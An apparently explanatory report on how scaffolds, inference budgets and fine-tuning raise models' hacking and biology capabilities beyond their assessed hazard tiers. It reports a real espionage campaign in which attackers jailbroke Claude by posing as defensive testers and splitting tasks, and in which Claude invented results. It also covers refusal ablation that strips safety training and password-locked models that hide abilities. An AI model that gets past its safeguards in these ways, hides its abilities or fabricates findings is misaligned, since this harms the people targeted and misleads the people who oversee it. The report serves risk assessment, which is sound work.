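Lifland, Becker and Campos attempted such a forecast for SaferAI, an AI risk assessment organisation, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*. They extended the 2023 analysis to estimate how gains grow over time, but described their estimates as very rough and warned of "(not always well-justified) guess-work". They mainly concluded that the data were insufficient, and called for experiments on how enhancements combine and for direct tests of dangerous abilities. Direct tests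 would be more useful for setting a margin, because developers define their tiers by what a model can do, and the same compute-equivalent gain might barely affect one dangerous ability and greatly increase another.

Researchers still lack a reliable trend for capability gains made without retraining. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) reviews estimates of how quickly better software reduces the compute needed to train a model to a given ability. The estimates range from a 1.1-fold to a 300-fold reduction a year. None fully captures improvements made after pre-training, partly because developers publish too little about the compute they spend on them.

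### Reasoning training

The 2023 range still fits reasoning training, one of the most important enhancements since then, although the compute needed to run the model now matters much more. In reasoning training, developers fine-tune a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) compared o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. The study fitted a curve to the scores of OpenAI's ordinary models against their training compute, then used it to estimate how much compute such a model would have needed to match o1. On a test of PhD-level science questions, the gain was equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 9. Across three science and mathematics tests, the estimated multiples for OpenAI and Anthropic models were mostly between 1 and 100, with a central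 value of about 10. The extra training probably took less than 20% of the original compute.

However, reasoning models also write much more before they answer, and each extra word costs money. Using data from Anthropic's models, Epoch AI attributed about half the gain to training and half to longer reasoning. The philosopher Toby Ord reanalyzed the data in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) and attributed a larger share to longer reasoning. Even with extended reasoning switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about twice as much as its predecessor, so Epoch AI had attributed some of the effect of longer answers to training.

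Ord therefore compared the two models at equal length. On a test of competition mathematics, the newer model improved by 34 points in total, but by only 6 at equal length. The other 28 points, or 82% of the gain, came from writing up to 30 times as much. On two other tests, longer output accounted for 63% and 92% of the gain. Both analyses assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the earlier model plus reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

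The training still matters, because the model learned from it how to make good use of long answers. But once a developer releases such a model, much of the possible gain depends on how much computing a user pays for.

Smaller models can learn to reason from a larger model's worked answers. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of five sizes on answers from the same teacher, with or without its reasoning. On open-ended mathematics, a model with 3 billion weights scored 55.4% when trained with the reasoning and 39.9% without it. The higher score slightly beat that of a model with 14 billion weights trained on plain answers. Training on reasoning took far more compute, though, and for the same money a larger ordinary model usually did as well or better. That comparison matters to a company planning a new model, but it matters less for the tier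 of an existing small model, because anyone who already has the weights can still gain those 15 points.

### More computing per task

A model's results can also depend heavily on when testers stop it. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute (AISI) gave six models much larger token budgets than published tests usually allow. Tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write. The models all used the same simple scaffold and could submit many answers to each problem.

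| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

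The figures behind the two largest averages vary widely between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. The software gains are small partly because testers already allow large budgets for those tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software results by about 25%.

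On the medical test, by contrast, a computing budget about 600 times larger made almost no difference. AISI suggests that more computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. Feedback also helped on Humanity's Last Exam, where models gained 15.5 points when testers told them whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they did not. In both cases, the researchers counted a problem as solved if any submitted answer was correct, so these gains assume a user who can recognise the right one.

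Small token budgets are particularly misleading for long tasks. AISI estimates that an AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's work. If testers stop every attempt at the same token limit, they cut off the longest tasks first. These may be the tasks that would put a model in a high hazard tier, such as carrying out a whole cyberattack.

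McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually make better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while later ones generally kept improving. A developer that bases its safety margin on how much older models gained may therefore make it too small for a new one.

More computing at run time cannot replace training indefinitely. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared public test scores and found that gains shrink and eventually stop as models use more tokens. To reach 70% on a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with ten times as many operations needed 111,300. The ratio between these token counts is about 14, although Ruiloba Portilla puts it at about 25. Both ratios are consistent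 with an earlier estimate by Villalobos, who co-wrote the 2023 study, and a colleague that 10 to 100 times more computing at run time can replace a tenfold increase in training.

Running costs are also falling. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of tests falls by a factor of about 73 a year. Much of this comes from newer, more efficient models, so the cost of running an old model falls more slowly. Still, many more people may later be able to run a model at a scale that only a large laboratory could afford when the developer set its tier.

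### Scaffolds on recent models

Good scaffolding can still produce large gains, but it doesn't do so reliably. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compares basic agents with the best published results. On a test of real software bugs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% with the basic agent and 62.2% in the best published result. The higher figure may reflect better tools and more computation as well as better scaffolding.

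*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on general research tasks, such as finding facts online and reading files, to isolate the scaffold's effect. On the harder tasks, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 points for GPT-5.5. The Opus figure excludes runs affected by a software fault; counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. Among the three Anthropic models, the strongest gained the most on the harder tasks, although Starace had expected scaffolds to matter less for more capable models. The simplest scaffold had a different set of web tools, which may explain some of the difference between scaffolds.

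METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no such gain. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs for them. It compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models. Neither Claude Opus 4.5 nor GPT-5 did significantly better in its maker's scaffold than in METR's, and giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the result. However, METR's agents worked alone, while people mostly use these products interactively and correct the agent as it works. They might therefore gain more from these scaffolds than METR's results suggest.

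## The same models on hacking tests with better tools and scaffolding

Hacking tests are convenient for measuring how much outside support matters, because a computer can usually check whether an attack worked. Many are capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which the tester hides a short string of text, called the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the model must find and submit it. Researchers can run the same model on the same challenges with different tools, software and amounts of computing power, then compare the scores. These scores also measure a dangerous ability directly, unlike compute-equivalent gain.

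### Early scores that were too low

In April 2024, Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that included finding and exploiting memory errors in C++ programs. Its developers concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence. However, the memory-error test gave the model a program's source code and asked for a single input that would break it. The model could not write out reasoning, run the program or correct a near miss.

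Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, thought this made the task unrealistically hard. They built Naptime, a framework that let models reason at length, browse the source code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. It also checked automatically whether each proposed attack worked. An attempt could last up to 16 steps. The table gives the scores on one group of tests, in which the model had to exploit a buffer overflow (a flaw that lets a program write more data than a block of memory can hold).

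| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Meta had scored GPT-4 Turbo at 0.05, so a tester relying on that result would have thought the model almost useless for this task. With Naptime, it scored 0.71 on a single attempt. Extra attempts alone explain little of the improvement, because 20 attempts with Meta's prompt raised the score only to 0.20, and all of those successes were partial.

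GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from the same tools. Glazunov and Brand explain that a model has to chain several tool calls to benefit from Naptime, and that smaller models often fail at one of them. Part of the problem was also that the researchers' prompt left out that the program contained a vulnerability. When they added a sentence telling the model to find and exploit one, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

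On a second group of tests, which involved more advanced memory errors, some of the apparent gain came from faults in the tests. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 to 0.76 with Naptime and 20 attempts, but the researchers had also added a standard program that detects memory errors more reliably. With that program and Meta's original prompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 on one attempt, almost as much as the 0.36 it scored with Naptime. Some of the problems also had an easy solution that Meta had not intended. After the researchers removed it, the score with Naptime and 20 attempts fell to 0.55.

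Later that year, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research obtained a similar improvement with even simpler methods, described in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024). They used the 85 usable challenges in InterCode-CTF, a set from a competition for high school students. They started with a basic agent that could take ten actions and see only a shortened record of its recent ones. In this agent, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 30% of the challenges with one attempt at each and 50% with ten attempts.

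The researchers then showed GPT-4o its full history, installed common security tools, made it answer in a fixed format and prompted it to reason before each action. Its score rose from 30% to 83%. The final version reached 95%, but it used a second model, o1-preview, for planning and allowed up to five attempts at each challenge. The rise to 83% is therefore a better measure of how much the tools and scaffolding helped GPT-4o.

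To find out which changes mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time from the final version, which had solved 81 challenges. It solved eight fewer without the fixed answer format and three fewer without the extra software packages. Many of the early failures had little to do with hacking skill. Some agents had found the flag but run out of actions before submitting it.

When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o mini for everything except planning, the final version still solved 83%. GPT-4o had solved only 50% in the basic agent, even with twice as many attempts.

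Memorisation may have inflated these scores. The agent sometimes submitted flags from unrelated challenges, which suggests that some of the answers were in its training data. When the researchers told it to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, although seven of those challenges were straightforward. But memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the gain, because GPT-4o had the same training data when it ran in the basic agent.

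### What $36 of computing can add

Neither project limited how much effort an attacker could spend. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) limited the attacker to eight hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI, at a cost of less than $36. The researchers used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight programming model, and assumed that the attacker had no help from human experts or stronger models. The model solved 58% of the 36 InterCode-CTF challenges set aside for testing in one attempt.

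The researchers tried five ways to spend the budget:

- making repeated attempts at the same challenge
- allowing more rounds of action within each attempt
- having the model write itself new advice after each failure
- fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts at other challenges
- having the model redesign its own scaffolding

Written advice worked best, improving the original score by more than 40%, so that the model solved over 81% of the challenges. After ten rounds of advice, the average number of unsolved challenges had fallen from about 16 to 7. Simply trying again did almost as well. Giving the model more rounds within each attempt helped less, partly because it tended to get stuck and repeat the same command. Fine-tuning also worked, with only 33 successful attempts as training data, but it used most of the budget.

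These gains depend on whether an attacker can try again. Someone with a copy of a program can attack it thousands of times in private, whereas a login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords. The gain of more than 40% applies to targets that allow repeated attempts. If a target allows only one, the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand, and Wei and colleagues found that a small budget produces smaller gains that way. This limit matters less if the attacker can build a copy of the target to practise on, or is willing to break into any one of many similar companies.

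Wei and colleagues recommend that testers increase the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped. Readers often can't check this from published results. When McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources for the general benchmarks they studied, 42 gave no token limit and 34 did not state the number of attempts per task.

### Attacks on whole networks

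A CTF challenge usually involves one puzzle or one computer. An attacker who wants a company's customer database may have to break into a web server, find a password there, use it to reach a second machine and then copy the data out unnoticed. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could carry out multi-step attacks like this. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, built 40 simulated networks with 22 to 50 computers each. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 five trials of up to 75 minutes on each network, and counted a network as a success if the model captured at least one important file or machine in any trial.

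Sonnet 4 succeeded on 3 of the 40 networks with ordinary command-line tools and a prompt written with an expert's help. It succeeded on 37 with Incalmo, a toolkit built by the researchers. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees. The results are weaker by stricter measures, since Sonnet 4 succeeded in all five trials on 28 networks and captured everything of value on only nine.

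With Incalmo, the model chooses a general task, such as scanning part of the network or moving to another machine, and conventional software turns that choice into commands. The software also records what the attacker has found and which routes are open. The researchers tested these parts separately on a smaller set of networks.

When models had to choose among low-level actions instead of general tasks, none of ten models succeeded on any of ten networks. Without access to Incalmo's records, models succeeded on one to five fewer networks. In another test, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed on all three networks when it had to plan the attack and carry out every task itself. When conventional software handled all but one kind of task, the model succeeded on up to all three networks, depending on which kind it had to do itself.

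The Incalmo toolkit made more difference than model size. Small models with Incalmo succeeded on nine of ten networks, while larger models without it succeeded on two.

The model and Incalmo together could do things that neither could do alone. Incalmo carried out the hacking on the model's orders, but conventional software without a model also did badly. Caldera, an established attack tool with a library of over 1,000 actions and no language model, largely failed when the researchers tried it. A hazard tier based on effective capability should therefore reflect what the combination can do, especially since the researchers published Incalmo's code for anyone to use.

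The simulated networks were easier than most real targets, because nobody was defending them and the attacks relied on known flaws. Anthropic's *Cyber toolkits*, a summary of earlier results from the same project, adds that the researchers built some of the tools for these scenarios, and that an attacker would need new tools to threaten real networks. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of AI systems for testing network security, argues that such simulations are too small and static to support general conclusions about large companies. The jump from 3 to 37 is good evidence that a specialised toolkit can greatly improve a model's results, but it is a poor guide to how often a model with such a toolkit would succeed against real networks.

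Newer models need the toolkit less. In January 2026, Anthropic published results on a simulation of the 2017 breach at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had given up without Incalmo, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the attack in two of five trials using only standard, freely available tools. *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that barriers to this kind of use "are rapidly coming down". However, Sonnet 4.5 made no meaningful progress without the toolkit on five of the nine networks in the new tests.

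### Larger run-time budgets

A user can also improve a model's hacking results by letting it work for longer, which takes much less skill than building a toolkit. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests that the institute ran with Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking abilities. Until recently, most models stopped making progress early in a long attempt, so a larger budget mainly raised the cost. Models released since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allowed.

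For about 8% of the tasks in AISI's tests, models succeeded only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. At the higher limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. An attacker can easily afford that, but a tester who must run hundreds of tasks many times may not be able to.

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so further gains take more and more tokens. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens adds about as much as going from 5 to 10 million. Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. At a very low budget, this figure is high because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest point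 gives a rough idea of how much a sensible attacker would spend.

In work published in July 2026, AISI used METR's time horizon measure, defined here as the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's horizon on hacking tasks grew from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. For the most capable models, it grew from roughly 2 hours to 14. If a tier began at a full day's expert work, those models would fall below the boundary with the smaller budget and above it with the larger one.

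The budget also affects how fast models appear to be improving. Among models released over the previous year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A developer that estimates future progress from low-budget tests may therefore schedule its next review too late.

Scaffolding still contributes to these results. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI added software that condensed the earlier history of each attempt. AISI could not say exactly how much of the gain came from this software and how much from the models. But newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of scaffolding, so the models must account for some of the difference.

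Like other long tasks, long attacks need large token budgets. One of AISI's simulations, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this simulation and one of an industrial control system. Results rose with the logarithm of the computing budget, and the researchers saw no plateau.

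AISI found the same pattern with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the model. This version completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. Unlike the other results here, this improvement may come from changes to the weights. The model's name stayed the same, so a tier attached to the name could have covered two versions with different abilities.

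These simulations lack some of the security features of real networks. AISI concluded only that the earlier version of Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had gained access to the network. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested leading systems on realistic networks. They could bypass some defences, but they missed hidden points of entry and set off warnings, and their results varied widely between runs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also considered current models' attacks fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

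The same paper reports that, by August 2026, a few closed models were no longer the only ones that could autonomously attack weakly defended company networks. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can limit how many tokens a suspicious customer uses, but it cannot do this when people run an open-weight model themselves.

### Why custom scaffolding sometimes adds little

The large gains from Naptime and Incalmo seem to conflict with METR's finding that Claude Code and Codex did no better than its own general-purpose scaffolds. However, METR compared them on a broad set of tasks, many of them in software engineering, rather than on hacking specifically. Its comparison is still the most direct evidence that polished agent software can add little to a recent model.

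METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple scaffold in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, METR repeatedly drew random samples from the results. Claude Code did better in 50.7% of the samples, close to the 50% expected if neither scaffold were better. For GPT-5, METR compared Codex with Triframe, a scaffold that has the model propose several actions and rate them before taking one. Codex did better in only 14.5% of the samples.

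The specialised scaffolds sometimes hindered the models. In Codex, GPT-5 often ended by offering further help, even though there was no user to reply. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 once made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor only at the last step, and submitted it anyway. METR inspected cases where the commercial scaffolds did much worse and fixed scoring errors that had rejected correct answers, so simple technical faults probably don't explain the result.

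The comparison can't rule out a moderate gain. METR admits that its adapted versions of Claude Code and Codex were imperfect, and that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might have done better in Codex. It doubts that this version would more than double the time horizon, but even a smaller increase could matter for a model just below a tier boundary.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) also found signs that the advantage of custom scaffolding was shrinking. On SWE-bench, a software engineering test, the lead of the best scaffolds over a basic one peaked at almost 40% in late 2024 and then narrowed. AISI could not tell whether scaffolding had become less useful, the test had become too easy, or scaffold builders had not yet caught up with the newest models. But on hacking tasks, better scaffolding consistently improved scores, according to a summary of the report by techUK, a technology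 trade association (*UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*).

Much of the conflict comes from the studies' different baselines. Naptime's baseline was a model with no tools and no room to reason, while METR's was a working agent that could run commands, see the results and use 8 million tokens or more. The first usable scaffold gives a model abilities it otherwise lacks, and later refinements mostly help it use those abilities more efficiently. Palisade's results fit this pattern: its simple agent far outperformed the basic one, but a more elaborate method that explored several lines of attack at once did not improve on the best result.

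Scaffolding seems to help most when a model is good enough to use the tools but not good enough to do the same work without them. GPT-3.5 Turbo was too weak to use Naptime's tools, while Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes do without Incalmo. As models improve, they stop needing a particular toolkit on easier tests but may still need it to succeed on harder ones. This would explain why Sonnet 4.5 could attack the Equifax simulation without help but made no progress on more than half of the networks.

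The contents of the scaffolding also matter. Claude Code and Codex mainly organise work that METR's own scaffolds already made possible, while Incalmo supplies software that reliably carries out specific steps of an attack. A comparison of general-purpose products is therefore weak evidence of how much a specialised toolkit would add.

The effect of a larger run-time token budget also differed between tests. Extra tokens barely helped in METR's test, but AISI found large gains on hacking tasks. AISI increased the budget by much more, and hacking gives a model frequent feedback. AISI notes that METR's results suggest the gains may not extend to all software engineering tasks.

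A developer that tests a new model in a simple, working scaffold with a large token budget will probably see most of the improvement that general-purpose agent software can provide, but it will miss the effect of a specialised toolkit that someone publishes a year later.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, an account of hackers who had used its models against real organisations. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few.

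The hackers used Claude Code inside a framework they had built. The framework split each attack into smaller jobs, passed them to copies of Claude, and carried the results from one stage to the next. It also connected Claude to network scanners, password crackers and other tools, most of them standard open-source programs that security testers already use. The hackers wrote little malicious software themselves, and their main technical contribution was connecting existing parts.

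The group also got past Claude's safeguards by telling the model that it was running defensive tests for a legitimate security company, and by giving it tasks that looked harmless on their own. This gave the group access to abilities that Anthropic had tried to withhold, though it did not make Claude any better at hacking. The campaign combined two changes that can make a tier wrong: a more powerful system around the model and a failure of its safeguards.

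Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, including mapping networks, finding flaws, writing attack code, collecting passwords and sorting stolen data. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack. They chose the targets, decided when to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, and selected which data to take. The percentage is hard to interpret because ten minutes spent by a person choosing the right target may contribute more than a thousand scans run by a model.

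Claude also slowed the hackers down by overstating its findings and sometimes inventing results. It claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery. The hackers had to check its findings, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* similarly found that models relied on people for overall objectives, orchestration and error correction.

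Several security experts doubted Anthropic's account. The company did not publish the technical traces, such as network addresses and file signatures, that other defenders would need to look for the same attackers. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that the report made bold claims without verifiable evidence. In Ars Technica, Dan Tentler of Phobos Group questioned why attackers would get such obedient and effective work from models that often refuse or frustrate other users. Other researchers compared Claude to older automated hacking tools, which helped attackers but did not transform what they could do. Anthropic also corrected its initial claim that the attack made thousands of requests per second, saying instead that it made thousands in total, often several per second.

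These objections are mostly about how much Claude did and how new the campaign was. They give less reason to doubt that hackers connected a commercial model to ordinary tools and used it in real attacks. If Anthropic's account is broadly right, the model, tools, framework and human operators together could break into some organisations. We can't tell from the campaign what Claude could have done alone, or how many of the break-ins the same people would have managed without it, because there was nothing to compare it with.

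Building the framework presumably took some skill, but such skill may be becoming less necessary. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* points out that Claude Code can now write and run attack scripts on demand, and that chatbots can help a beginner install it. RAND also saw one model build on another model's progress against a target, which saved time and money.

Anthropic's tests from the same period show how an assessment of a model can miss what a system built around it can do. The company released Claude Sonnet 4.5 about two weeks after it detected the campaign. Feedback from its expert testers suggested that the new model could not conduct advanced or mostly autonomous cyber operations. That may well have been correct, but the hackers used common tools and people made the main decisions, so the hackers did not need a model that was an advanced attacker or fully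 autonomous.

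## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Anthropic could detect the 2025 espionage campaign because the hackers ran Claude through the company's own service. If they had downloaded an open-weight model instead, they could have fine-tuned it for hacking and run it on their own machines, where its developer could not have monitored their use.

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, it had fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and had concluded that even this version did not reach OpenAI's "High" tier. The experiment is good evidence about the model's tier at release, but whether the tier stays the same depends on what other people can do with the model afterwards.

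### A release that nobody can reverse

Anyone can download gpt-oss-120b, run it on a single high-end chip and change its weights. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company can neither add safeguards after release nor revoke access. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b is downloaded over 3 million times a month from one popular website. If OpenAI moved the model to a higher tier today, that might warn people, but it would not change the existing copies.

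OpenAI might also never learn that the tier had become too low. Its policy covers significant changes in how the company deploys a model, but outsiders who fine-tune gpt-oss don't have to tell OpenAI what they made. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that, without systematic tracking, people may not notice that an open-weight model has crossed a dangerous threshold until someone has misused it.

Closed models share part of this problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights misses the real weakness, because most commercial developers also sell fine-tuning access, which researchers have used to remove safeguards from the closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, a company that runs the fine-tuning itself can inspect the training data, test the result and close the customer's account. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) accepts that closed models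 are vulnerable, but notes that removing protections is far cheaper and irreversible once the weights are public.

### What refusals hold back

Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning can undo this training, so that the model gives help it was already able to give. It can also teach the model new skills. The difference matters for a model's hazard tier because removing refusals takes little effort and has predictable results, while teaching new skills takes more effort and may not work.

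Researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, using less than $200 of compute. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that such changes use too little compute to count as significant modifications under legal tests like the EU's, which sets the threshold at one-third of the original training compute. People have published thousands of open-weight models fine-tuned to disable safeguards.

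In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at the safety organisation FAR.AI present tools that strip a model's safeguards and test it before and after, to measure how much danger its refusals prevent. They applied the tools to Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models on just 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. They also tried refusal ablation, which needs no training. It compares a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, finds the pattern associated with refusing, and edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce that pattern.

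Ideally, the researchers would have asked dangerous questions and had experts check the answers. They knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself help attackers. They therefore used a proxy:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of harmless multiple-choice questions about weapons-relevant knowledge that the model answers correctly. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model agrees to answer.

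In biology, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while those without safeguards complied with up to 95%. At 85% accuracy, raising compliance from 4% to 95% would raise the proxy score from 0.03 to 0.81, but at 55% accuracy the score would reach only 0.52.

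The gap between the original and stripped models therefore grew with size. Most of the original models scored below 0.05 regardless of size, because their refusals hid the growth in their knowledge. One exception was a 70-billion-weight model that complied unusually often despite its safeguards. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models showed the same widening gap.

The proxy exaggerates the danger if a model knows the harmless facts but answers dangerous questions badly. A model that knew nothing but always complied would still score 0.25 by guessing among four options. Fine-tuning also typically lowered the stripped models' scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points. Refusal ablation caused almost no such loss.

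Even with these faults, the results show why it is a mistake to test only the released version of an open-weight model. Such a test mostly measures refusals that any determined user can remove. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open models without safeguards.

### How OpenAI built its worst case

OpenAI tried both to remove gpt-oss's refusals and to make the model more capable. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) envision an attacker who has strong technical skills, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

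The researchers mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. This reduced its refusal rate to nearly zero without damaging its general abilities.

For biology, OpenAI trained the model to use a web browser while answering questions from public and private collections. OpenAI also gave it laboratory procedures in which another model had planted errors, and rewarded it for finding the errors. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained it on 264 capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking challenges with a command line, common security tools and a browser that blocked sites with the solutions.

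They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High in both areas. For biology, they also used three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions on making biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge (multiple choice) | 80% for the experts' most common answers | Below 80%, about level with o3 |
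| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below the experts and o3 |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3 |
| Professional-level CTF challenges | Not measured | 3 points below o3 |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | Not measured | 0% without hints, the same as o3 |

The effect of refusals is clearest in the first row, where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer the questions. After the extra training, it outscored the experts, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had become more capable. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

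The extra training achieved very little in cybersecurity, raising the score on professional CTF challenges by a small amount that could have been chance. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser didn't help much either. The fine-tuned model did not try to use it in 74% of attempts and found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from poor general working habits, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or giving up on promising approaches.

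The researchers also tried other ways to improve its hacking, including training it on a stronger model's successful attempts and having it choose among several possible next steps. None added more than four percentage points. They then estimated how many attempts the model would need at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them, using

success rate = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, *k* is the number of attempts, and an α below 1 allows for repeated mistakes. The estimate was 367 attempts. Wallace and colleagues think that many attempts might be practical for someone privately searching open-source code for flaws, but would deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

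OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews such tests, concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in biology or cybersecurity. The company also concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models.

### Checking for hidden ability

When extra training barely improves a score, the model may lack the ability, or the training may have failed to bring it out. Researchers usually can't tell which, because they don't know what the model can do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues solved this problem by using models in which they had hidden abilities themselves.

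The researchers trained models to answer well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. Anyone testing such a model without the password would underestimate it. The researchers then fine-tuned the models without using the password and checked how close their scores came to the ones they got with it.

On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, training on a single correct solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked each with a different password. Training on answers from a weaker model recovered only part of the ability.

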